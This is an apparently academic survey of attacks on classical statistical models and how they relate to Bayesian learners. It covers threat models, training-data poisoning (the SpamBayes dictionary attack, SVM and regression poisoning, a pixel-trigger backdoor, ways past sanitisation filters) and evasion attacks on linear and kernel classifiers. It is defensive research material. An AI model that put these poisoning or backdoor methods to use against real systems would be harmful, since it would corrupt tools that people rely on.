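# Attacks on classical statistical models and how far they carry over to Bayesian learners

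## What is an attack on a statistical model, and what is a Bayesian learner?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A spam filter or fraud detector works on the assumption that future data will resemble its training data. Someone who profits from the system's mistakes can break that assumption on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the literature at more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

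Most research on these attacks concerns classical models, meaning models whose training searches for the single best setting of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and keeps only that setting. A Bayesian learner instead keeps a probability distribution over all the settings and averages over it when it predicts. An attack designed to change a single setting may not make sense against a distribution, but a distribution is not obviously harder to change.

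### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, sets out this scheme in full, and later surveys use much the same one.

An attacker may want to get something harmful past a system that otherwise keeps working (an integrity violation), cause so many errors that people stop using the system (an availability violation), or extract private information about the model, its users or its data. The attack may be targeted, affecting a few chosen cases such as one customer's transactions, or indiscriminate, making predictions worse in general. The attacker may also need one particular wrong answer or accept any wrong answer.

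Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker may know into the training data, the features (the measured properties that the model takes as input), the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, which is rarely realistic but gives the defender a worst case to plan for. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, typically the features and the type of algorithm. This attacker usually collects similar data, trains a substitute model and attacks it, hoping that the attack transfers to the real one. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows what the system is for and needs a rough idea of its features. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never runs will not fool a detector that watches programs while they run.

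Capability covers which data the attacker can tamper with, and how much of it. The limit on the amount is the attacker's budget, such as fifty training records or a maximum distance between the original input and the altered one. Some limits come from the attacker's own goals. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that a spammer gains nothing by rewriting an advertisement until it no longer sells the product.

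The most important division within capability is between poisoning and evasion. Poisoning changes the training data so that the model learns something wrong. Suppose a shop owner wants a rival to miss the orders that customers send by email, a motive suggested in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011). The owner sends the rival junk messages full of ordinary words. When the rival's spam filter retrains on these messages, it gives the ordinary words high spam scores and starts putting genuine orders in the spam folder. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists real cases of poisoning, including Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them.

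An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model without altering its training. A common example is a spammer who pads a message with words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek tested this in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using two filters trained on messages from Hotmail users. An attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, while one who could send test messages needed 30. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) later showed that a single well-chosen word raised the share of spam a filter missed from 19% to 50%, although the 50% figure varied widely across splits of the data.

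Some attacks need access to both the training data and the trained model's inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern to the training data and later puts the same pattern in an input, which makes the model output the answer the attacker chose.

### One set of parameters, or a distribution over them

Write $D$ for the training data, with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and $\theta$ for the vector of parameters. A classical model comes out of a minimisation:

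$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \left[\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \lambda R(\theta)\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model $f_\theta$ predicts record $i$. The optional term $R$, with weight $\lambda$, penalises extreme parameter values. The result $\hat\theta$ is a point estimate, and every later prediction is computed as if it were the true value of $\theta$.

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior $\pi(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive, and a likelihood $\pi(y \mid x, \theta)$, the probability of an outcome if the parameters were $\theta$. Training combines them into the posterior:

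$$\pi(\theta \mid D) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n \pi(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the whole thing add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per record, so deleting a record removes exactly one term and duplicating it counts that term twice. To predict the outcome for a new input $x$, the learner averages over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive distribution:

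$$\pi(y \mid x, D) = \int \pi(y \mid x, \theta)\,\pi(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

The two learners can be more closely related than their formulas suggest. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior, then $\hat\theta$ is the value at which the posterior is highest. Both learners then use the same data and assumptions, but the classical model keeps only this one value from the posterior.

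A classical point estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 7 of 10 spam messages. The classical estimate of its frequency is 0.7. A Bayesian learner that began with all frequencies equally plausible ends with a posterior with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.13. If the word instead appears in 700 of 1,000 messages, there is a hundred times as much evidence, but the point estimate is still 0.7. The posterior mean is now 0.70, and the standard deviation has dropped to about 0.014.

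That shrinking spread is epistemic uncertainty: it comes from limited knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Another kind never shrinks. Even a learner with the exact frequency could not tell whether the next spam message will contain the word. Statisticians call this irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty. In Bayesian linear regression the two sit side by side. In an example from Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, where the noise has a known variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction at $x$ is

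$$x^\top \Sigma_n x + \sigma^2$$

where $\Sigma_n$ is the posterior covariance of the regression coefficients. The first term is epistemic. It falls as records accumulate, and it is large for inputs that lie in directions the training data barely covered. The second term is the noise, and no amount of data removes it.

### Computing a posterior

The trouble is $Z$. Computing it means integrating over every possible parameter vector, which is out of reach for most models.

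A few are simple enough to avoid the problem. If the prior is conjugate to the likelihood, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, updating takes only arithmetic. This is true of the word-frequency example and of linear regression with normal priors and normal noise.

Posterior sampling, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), is the general-purpose method. In its basic form, the algorithm proposes a parameter vector near the current one and accepts or rejects the move by comparing the posterior at the two points. $Z$ cancels in the comparison, so the algorithm never has to compute it. After a warm-up period, the chain visits parameter vectors in proportion to their posterior probability, and an average over the visited vectors replaces the integral. But successive draws are similar, so getting a good sample can take a long run.

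Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions, often a separate normal distribution for each parameter, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here usually means Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(\theta)\,\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

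The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the distributions. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.51 with the fair coin first and 0.37 with the biased coin first. Variational inference normally puts the approximation first, which heavily penalizes it for placing probability where the posterior has almost none. The approximation therefore tends to be too narrow, and a learner that relies on it may understate its uncertainty even without an attack. Attackers can also use KL divergence. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) uses it to measure how far a poisoned posterior still is from the target posterior, which is the one the attacker wants the victim to reach.

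The experiments often use two more elaborate Bayesian models, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. A Gaussian process puts its prior directly on functions. It treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, and a rule called a kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. With normal noise and a fixed kernel, the posterior has a closed form, and with the usual kernels its uncertainty grows away from the training inputs. A Bayesian neural network is an ordinary neural network with a distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. To predict, it averages the outputs of many networks drawn from that distribution. Its posterior has no closed form and takes a lot of computation to sample, so in practice attacks target an approximation of the network, and a result for one approximation may not hold for another.

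### The naive Bayes trap

Many of the early attacks have "Bayes" in the description and concern classical models all the same. A naive Bayes spam filter computes

$$P(\text{spam} \mid \text{words}) \propto P(\text{spam}) \prod_i P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})$$

and does the same for legitimate mail. It is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within each class. The formula is Bayes' rule, but the rule applies to the label of a message, with the word frequencies taken as known. Those frequencies are point estimates, which Dalvi and colleagues describe as learned "simply by counting". Lowd and Meek show that the filter boils down to one fixed weight per word and a threshold. It would store 0.7 for "invoice" and forget whether ten messages or a thousand stood behind the number.

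Practical filters smooth their counts by adding a small constant to each, which amounts to using a prior and keeping only the posterior mean. If the filter only checks whether each word is present, a learner that kept the full posterior for every word frequency would give a message the same score. It would also have a measure of how uncertain that score was, which the ordinary filter lacks.

The older literature does not make this distinction. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) is about naive Bayes filters, and Huang and colleagues list "a Bayesian learner or a Support Vector Machine" among systems that retrain on new data. Their results on spam filters are evidence about classical models.

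### From spam filters to posteriors

Systematic work began in 2004 with Dalvi and colleagues, who treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer looks for the set of changes that gets a message through with the least effort or loss, and the filter's designer then builds a classifier that anticipates those changes. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's methods and the effort and losses they involve, which they concede is unlikely in practice. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly and studied what an attacker could learn about it by reverse engineering.

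Poisoning came slightly later. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, to 2006, and the first on spam filters to 2008. Later attacks poisoned support vector machines and linear regression. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients, the derivatives of a model's output with respect to its input, to find effective evasions of linear models and neural networks. The neural-network results drew so much attention that many papers began to date the field from 2014. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception and correct it in their survey.

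Bayesian models rarely appear in that history. Carreau and colleagues found them "notably underrepresented" in the general surveys, including Biggio and Roli's, and saw the same gap in Cinà and colleagues' review of more than 100 papers on poisoning. Arce and colleagues report a similar shortage of evasion attacks designed for Bayesian predictions. Rios Insua and colleagues brought Bayesian reasoning into the field in 2020, but to help the defender reason about the attacker; the systems under attack in their opening examples are an ordinary neural network and a naive Bayes filter. In November 2026, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, still described research on attacks against Bayesian analysis as at an earlier stage than research on attacks against other models.

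## How does corrupted training data mislead a classical model?

A classical model keeps the one parameter vector that minimises its training loss, so anyone who can add records to the training data can move that minimum. A small regression gives an idea of how far. Take ten records, all with input $x = 1$ and outcome $y = 2$, and fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, by least squares. The best slope is

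$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{20}{10} = 2$$

Suppose an attacker adds a single record at $x = 3$, $y = -6$. The top of the fraction falls by 18 and the bottom rises by 9, so the slope drops to 2/19, or about 0.11. One record in eleven has removed nearly all of the estimated relationship. Much of its effect comes from its distance from the origin, which statisticians call leverage. At $x = 1$, the same outcome of −6 would have lowered the slope only to 14/11, or about 1.27.

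### A problem inside a problem

With many features and a more complicated model, the attacker can't find the most damaging record by inspection. The attacker chooses data, the learner trains on them, and only the trained model reveals how good the choice was. Write $D$ for the clean training data, $P$ for the poisoned records and $V$ for a clean validation set, which the attacker uses to measure the damage. The attacker's task is then

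$$\max_{P \in \Phi}\; W\big(V, \hat\theta(P)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(P) = \arg\min_\theta\, L(D \cup P, \theta)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, with $L$ as the training loss. The left-hand part is the attack, where $W$ is usually the trained model's loss on $V$. The set $\Phi$ encodes the attacker's limits, such as the number of records and the range of values that would pass as genuine. Optimisation researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation contains another.

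The same formula covers attackers who want a particular mistake. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) handles this case by relabelling the validation records with the wrong answers the attacker wants, then minimising the loss on those labels instead of maximising it on the true ones.

Bilevel problems are hard to solve even when the training inside them is easy. The damage usually has several local maxima as a function of where the attacker places the poisoned record, so attackers accept a good one without trying to prove that it is the highest.

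### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Some learners are simple enough that an attacker can work out the best poisoned training data by reasoning. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) does this for SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score $P(w)$: the word's frequency in spam, divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail. It then pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value $x_0$:

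$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x_0 + N(w)\,P(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ sets the strength of the default. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words in a message and labels it spam, legitimate or "unsure".

An attacker can corrupt a spam filter's training data by sending junk mail full of ordinary words. Including a word raises that word's spam score without changing the scores of other words. The best attack message therefore contains every word that the victim's real correspondents might use, so in practice the attacker sends a dictionary.

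A few such messages are enough because most words are rare, so a hundred extra occurrences outweigh what the filter had learned about them. As a made-up example, suppose a word occurs in 40 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages, giving it a raw score of about 0.05. Adding 101 attack messages that all contain the word raises its score to 0.72.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on training sets of about 10,000 messages from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. Their most effective practical version used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts, which include slang and misspellings that an English dictionary lacks. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker's share of the text was much larger than 1% because the attack messages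 were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages combined.

An attacker who wants to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, can send shorter attack messages. In trials on 20 target messages, with 300 attack messages added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of each target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

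Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It trains small filters with and without each new message, compares their performance on 50 messages with known labels, and discards any message that lowers performance too much. In a preliminary test, RONI caught every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. RONI could not identify the messages aimed at a single target, because they harm the classification of an email that has not arrived yet.

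A second defence reset the filter's cut-off scores after each retraining, on the theory that a dictionary attack raises all scores together. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but it also sent almost all spam to "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

### The attacker's gradient

For most models the attacker needs a more general method. The usual one is to start with a poisoned record and repeatedly move it in the direction that increases the damage fastest. That direction is the gradient of $W$ with respect to the record's features, $x_c$. This gradient is difficult to compute because $x_c$ affects $W$ only through training, so the attacker has to know how the trained parameters change when the record moves.

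The conditions for a minimum supply the answer. At $\hat\theta$, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta, x_c) = 0$$

If the record moves slightly and the learner retrains, the new parameters must satisfy the same equation. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as $x_c$ changes, and so its total derivative with respect to $x_c$ is zero too. The record affects it in two ways, directly and through the parameters:

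$$B + H\,\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial x_c} = 0, \qquad B = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_c}\nabla_\theta L, \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta L$$

$H$, called the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Solving for the response of the parameters and applying the chain rule gives the attacker's gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial x_c} = -H^{-1}B, \qquad \nabla_{x_c} W = -B^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta W$$

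This is the implicit gradient, so named because the equation defines $\hat\theta$ without giving a formula for it.

The derivation assumes that the learner has a single optimum to follow as the data change, and that $H$ is invertible. Saddle points and poor local minima satisfy the same equation as the optimum, so researchers generally used the method on convex losses, where every stationary point is a global minimum. $H$ is not invertible if the training loss is flat to second order along some direction in parameter space. A Bayesian learner has no single $\hat\theta$ to follow, and in attacks on posteriors a posterior covariance takes the place of $H^{-1}$.

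In the small regression, the loss is $L = \tfrac12\sum_i (y_i - \theta x_i)^2$ and the poisoned record is at (3, −6), so $H$ is the sum of the squared inputs, 19, and $B$ is $2\hat\theta x_c - y_c$, about 6.63. The slope therefore changes at a rate of −6.63/19, or −0.35, as the record moves to the right. If the attacker moves it from 3 to 3.1, the formula predicts a slope of 0.070, and refitting the line gives 0.071. The attacker measures damage on clean records at (1, 2), so lowering the slope raises the loss, and the attacker should move the record further right. With the outcome held at −6, this raises the loss until the record reaches about $x = 7.9$, where the slope reaches its minimum of about −0.38 and the gradient is zero. If the attacker can lower the outcome as well, the slope can fall without limit, and only the constraints in $\Phi$ cap the damage.

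### Poisoning a support vector machine

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) applied this idea to one of the most popular classifiers of the time. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. Only the records on the margin or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary.

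The optimum changes smoothly as the poisoned record moves, as long as every training record keeps its status (on the margin, violating it, or safely beyond it). When a record changes status, the gradient formula stops applying. Biggio and colleagues therefore took many small steps and updated the solution after each one, starting from a copy of a genuine record with its label flipped.

The attack was tested on pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, using 100 images for training and another 500 to measure the damage. In the runs shown, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping an image's label without altering the image did much less damage. Following the gradient made a 7 mislabelled as a 1 begin to look like a 1, as its lower stroke lost its slant.

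One image in a training set of 100 has far more influence than one in 10,000 would. When Biggio and colleagues added more poisoned images, the average error kept rising, but results varied widely from run to run, which they attributed to the small samples. They also let the attacker choose the labels, which someone poisoning a spam filter usually can't do because the victim decides what counts as spam.

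### Neural networks and back-gradient optimisation

Neural networks violate both assumptions behind the implicit gradient, because their losses are not convex and engineers normally stop training before it reaches an exact minimum. Computation is also a problem, since inverting $H$ for $p$ parameters takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. Iterative methods avoid the inversion, but they still need training to have converged precisely.

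Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the question "where is the minimum?" with "where does training actually end up?". Suppose the learner takes $T$ steps of gradient descent, each of the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_c)$$

with step size $\eta$. The final parameters are then an explicit function of the poisoned record, built from $T$ simple operations, and the attacker can differentiate through them one at a time from last to first. Let $u$ start as $\nabla_\theta W$ at the final parameters and let $g$ start at zero. At each backward step, both updates use the current value of $u$:

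$$g \leftarrow g - \eta\,B^\top u, \qquad u \leftarrow u - \eta\,H u$$

After $T$ steps, $g$ is the attacker's gradient. The algorithm doesn't need to invert any matrix, and it can compute products such as $Hu$ without writing out $H$. Storing every intermediate $\theta_t$ would take too much memory for a large network, so the algorithm runs gradient descent in reverse and recovers the earlier parameters as it goes. Back-gradient optimisation is named after this reversal.

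Near an optimum, the method agrees with the implicit gradient. In the small regression, where $H = 19$, setting $\eta = 0.01$ means that each backward step multiplies $u$ by $1 - 0.19 = 0.81$. The contributions add up to $0.01/(1 - 0.81) = 1/19 = 1/H$, and twenty steps give 98.5% of that total.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether small neural networks resist poisoning better than linear classifiers. On spam data with 100 training messages, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error rate of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden units to 25%. On a malware task, the small network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. Another experiment used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs class probabilities, to recognise all ten MNIST digits. Poisoning just under 6% of the data almost doubled its error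 rate. In a targeted version of that attack, poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the error on the digit 8 from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the classifier labelled 8s as 3s.

Ten poisoned images among 1,000 raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, but only slightly increased the error of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. This is weak evidence that deep networks resist poisoning, because the task had only three digits and the attacker controlled only about 1% of the data. Muñoz-González and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

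### Regression, and a defence that trims

The classification attacks above fix the label at the start and change only the features, because the label comes from a short list. In regression the outcome is a number, so the attacker can optimise it too. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) optimised both in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, which they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning for linear regression.

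The experiments used data on house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. The models were ordinary least squares and three variants that penalise large weights, including ridge regression (which penalises squared weights) and LASSO (which penalises absolute values). The attacker supplied between 4% and 20% of the training data. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times that of the clean model. Optimising the outcomes, choosing better starting points and measuring damage on separate validation data all made the attack more damaging, although the best combination varied by dataset.

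Changes in warfarin dose are easier to interpret than squared errors. With 20% poison, the LASSO model's recommended dose changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. With 8% poison, the recommended dose still changed by about 75% or more for half the patients.

Jagielski and colleagues also built a crude attack that uses no gradients. It draws records from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and sets the outcome to whichever extreme is further from the model's prediction. On the housing data, this took about a tenth of a second, while the optimised attack took more than five minutes. The crude attack was usually only somewhat weaker, and it was stronger on one combination of model and dataset.

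Existing statistical methods for regression with bad data did poorly here. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight than least squares does, made the poisoned ridge model on the housing data worse by a factor of 3.28, and RONI made it 18% worse. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data and looks for one that fits most records, helped but left an error 4.66 times that of the clean model. Jagielski and colleagues explain that such methods look for outliers, while the poisoned records resemble the genuine data and mislead the model through their combined effect.

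Their own defence, TRIM, looks for the subset of records that a single line fits best. If there are $n$ genuine records and $p$ poisoned ones, TRIM

1. fits the model to a random subset of $n$ records,
2. computes the error of every record under that fit,
3. refits the model to the $n$ records with the smallest errors, and
4. repeats the last two steps until the loss stops falling.

TRIM needs one round on the eleven records of the small regression. If the random subset contains nine clean records and the poisoned one, the fitted slope is $(18 - 18)/(9 + 9) = 0$. Each clean record is 2 away from this line and the poisoned record is 6 away, so TRIM drops the poisoned record and recovers the slope of 2.

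TRIM also has an error guarantee for least squares without a penalty, provided it finds the best possible subset. Let $\alpha = p/n$. The mean squared error of TRIM's model over at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of the genuine records is then at most $1/(1 - \alpha)$ times the clean model's error on all its data, a factor of 1.25 when $\alpha = 0.2$. The algorithm may stop at a worse subset, and the guarantee then no longer applies, but in the experiments TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the clean model's.

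TRIM needs the number of poisoned records as an input, which a real defender would have to guess. Jagielski and colleagues also tested it against attacks optimised to damage an undefended regression. An attacker who knew about TRIM could look for poisoned records that fit the regression line closely enough to avoid being removed.

### Filters, and attacks that pass them

A simpler defence is to clean the data before training. The reasoning is that poisoned records must differ from genuine ones to have much effect, so discarding the most unusual records should remove them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, each set to discard 5% of the records in every class. The existing attacks they tried all failed, and they then designed new ones to evade the filters.

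| Filter | Which records it discards | How the new attacks get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Those far from the centre of their class | The attacker only considers records inside the limit |
| Slab | Those far from their class centre, measured along the line between the two centres | The same |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Poison in a tight cluster pulls the model towards fitting it |
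| Subspace | Those outside the few directions that account for most of the variation | The cluster helps determine those directions |
| Nearest neighbour | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The neighbours are poisoned too |

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned records need not limit what the attacker can achieve. Suppose a filter screens the training data for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, and the records it accepts form a convex set in each class. If an attacker can induce certain parameters with some number of poisoned records, the attacker can also induce them with no more records, placed at two distinct points, one per class. The theorem allows fractional copies of a record. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can evade this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

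One of their three attacks follows the implicit gradient and, after every step, moves the poison back into the region the filters accept. Another avoids most of the bilevel problem by first picking decoy parameters, which fit the training data well but do badly on test data, and then searching for poison that leads the learner to them. Poison built this way can have low loss under the poisoned model, so discarding badly fitted records doesn't remove it.

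With 3% poison, the attacks raised a support vector machine's error on Enron spam from 3% to 24%, and on the sentiment of film reviews from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters was used. The gradient attack raised the error on images of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but had no appreciable effect on MNIST images of 1s and 7s. The MNIST result fits a 2017 proof by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang that the distance and slab filters together limit the damage a small amount of poison can do to the 1s and 7s dataset. Filters can therefore work when the classes are compact and far apart, but they protect much less on text with thousands of features. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, so these error rates are close to a worst case.

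### Does regularisation help?

Penalising large parameters (regularisation) makes a model less sensitive to any single record. In the small regression, adding a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ changes the slope to $\sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, the clean slope is 1 and the poisoned slope is 2/29, about 0.07, so the poisoned record moves the slope by 0.93 instead of 1.89. But the clean slope is now wrong by 1 before any attack, and the poisoned slope is no closer to 2 than it was without the penalty. Because the penalty pulls parameters towards zero, it helps against an attacker who wants large parameters but not against one who wants to hide a relationship.

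Published results disagree in a similar way. In 2015, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that regularised linear classifiers were still badly vulnerable. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues objected that the 2015 experiments fixed the regularisation strength $\lambda$ in advance, whereas a sensible defender would choose it again after the data changed. They gave the defender a small set of trusted records. The attacker tries to maximise the loss on those records, while the defender adjusts $\lambda$ to minimise it.

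With 512 training records and up to 85 poisoned ones, the re-tuned $\lambda$ rose as the attack grew stronger. The test error of logistic regression increased moderately and then levelled off, and a neural network with two hidden layers behaved similarly. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at a very small value, the network's error rose to 12%. With a very large fixed $\lambda$, poisoning had almost no effect on the models, but they performed worse than the others without an attack.

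Koh and colleagues warn that stronger regularisation can also increase the damage from poisoning. A flexible model may be able to fit a few poisoned records without changing its other predictions, but a heavily penalised one can't fit them separately, and the compromise can make its predictions elsewhere worse. The two findings are compatible, since Koh and colleagues chose the penalty on clean data and then kept it fixed. A penalty set using trusted data protected the models in the 2020 experiments, and a defender without such data has no safe way to choose $\lambda$.

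### Recent work on classical and tabular models

Most of these attacks are between eight and eighteen years old, and they are the reference point for newer ones. Research on simple models has continued, including in two 2025 papers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* and *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared two simple attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. They trained the models on 8,000 images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Flipping 20% of the MNIST labels at random lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 90% to 83%, but lowered the random forest's accuracy by less than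 one percentage point.

They then tested a backdoor by stamping a small white square in the corner of some training images and labelling all of those images as class 0. When new images carried the same square, the trained model predicted class 0 at least 96.7% of the time for every model, dataset and poisoning rate, including the lowest rate of 5%. Accuracy on ordinary images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points. The forest, which the flipped labels had barely affected, was among the easiest models to backdoor, with a success rate of 100% in five of its six tests.

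The study used one random seed and did not optimise the poison, so small differences between the models may not mean much. The contrast in the forest's results is too large for these limitations to explain. Random errors tend to cancel when many trees vote, but most of the trees learn the same thing from a consistent pattern. Like a Bayesian learner, a forest predicts by averaging over many models, although it is not itself Bayesian.

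Tabular foundation models depart further from the classical setup. These large networks are trained in advance on many tables. They take a new table's labelled records as part of their input and predict the missing labels without further training. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is about corrupting those labelled records. Because a poisoned record is an input to a fixed network, an attacker who has the network can differentiate its prediction with respect to that record directly, without solving an inner training problem.

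## How are inputs altered to fool a trained classical model?

A spammer who can't change a filter's training data can still rewrite the spam. The attacker looks for a version of the input that still serves its purpose but that the model mislabels. This is usually easier than poisoning the training data, because the model stays fixed and the attacker doesn't have to predict how retraining would change it.

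### The smallest change for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score $g(x) = w^\top x + b$ from the weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and flags the input as malicious if the score is positive. The weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary, so the shortest way out runs straight back along it. The distance and the end point are

$$\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|}, \qquad x' = x - \frac{g(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

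A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and offset −1 gives the input (2, 1) a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The weight vector has length √5, so the input is 2/√5, or about 0.89, from the boundary. Moving the input that distance straight toward the boundary gives (1.2, 1.4), which scores zero. Any further step in the same direction makes the score negative.

The best change depends on how the attacker measures its size. A spammer who wants to alter as few words as possible cares about the total change over all features. That total is smallest when the spammer changes only the first feature, which has the larger weight, and moves to (1, 1). An attacker who wants no pixel of an image to change visibly cares about the largest change to any one feature, and so moves both features by 2/3, to (1.33, 1.67).

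Spreading the change across all the features works well when there are many of them. Moving each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. For an image of 784 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.05, changing each pixel by 2% of its range shifts the score by 0.78.

An attacker who stops just past the boundary is easy to beat, since the defender only has to move the threshold a little. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, therefore look for the lowest score within a budget:

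$$\min_{x}\; g(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the original input and $d$ measures the attacker's effort. If the attacker can move the input a straight-line distance of up to 1.5, the example's score drops from 2 to −1.35. Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should use such attacks and report the error rate at every budget. Minimal changes show how sensitive a model is, but they can make a weak defence look good. Carlini and Wagner pushed inputs further past the boundary and broke several defences that had held up against minimally altered inputs.

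### Following the gradient of a kernel machine

Many support vector machines have a curved boundary. They score an input by its similarity to the training records:

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x, x_i) + b$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity, $y_i$ is +1 for a malicious record and −1 for a legitimate one, and $\alpha_i \ge 0$ is the weight that training gave the record. The best direction now depends on where the input is. With the common Gaussian kernel, $k(x, x_i) = \exp(-\gamma\|x - x_i\|^2)$, the gradient is

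$$\nabla g(x) = -2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x, x_i)\,(x - x_i)$$

Moving an input against the gradient of the model's score takes it away from nearby malicious records and towards nearby legitimate ones. In the attack by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker takes a short step in this direction, moves the input back to the maximum allowed distance from the original if it has gone too far, and repeats until the score stops falling.

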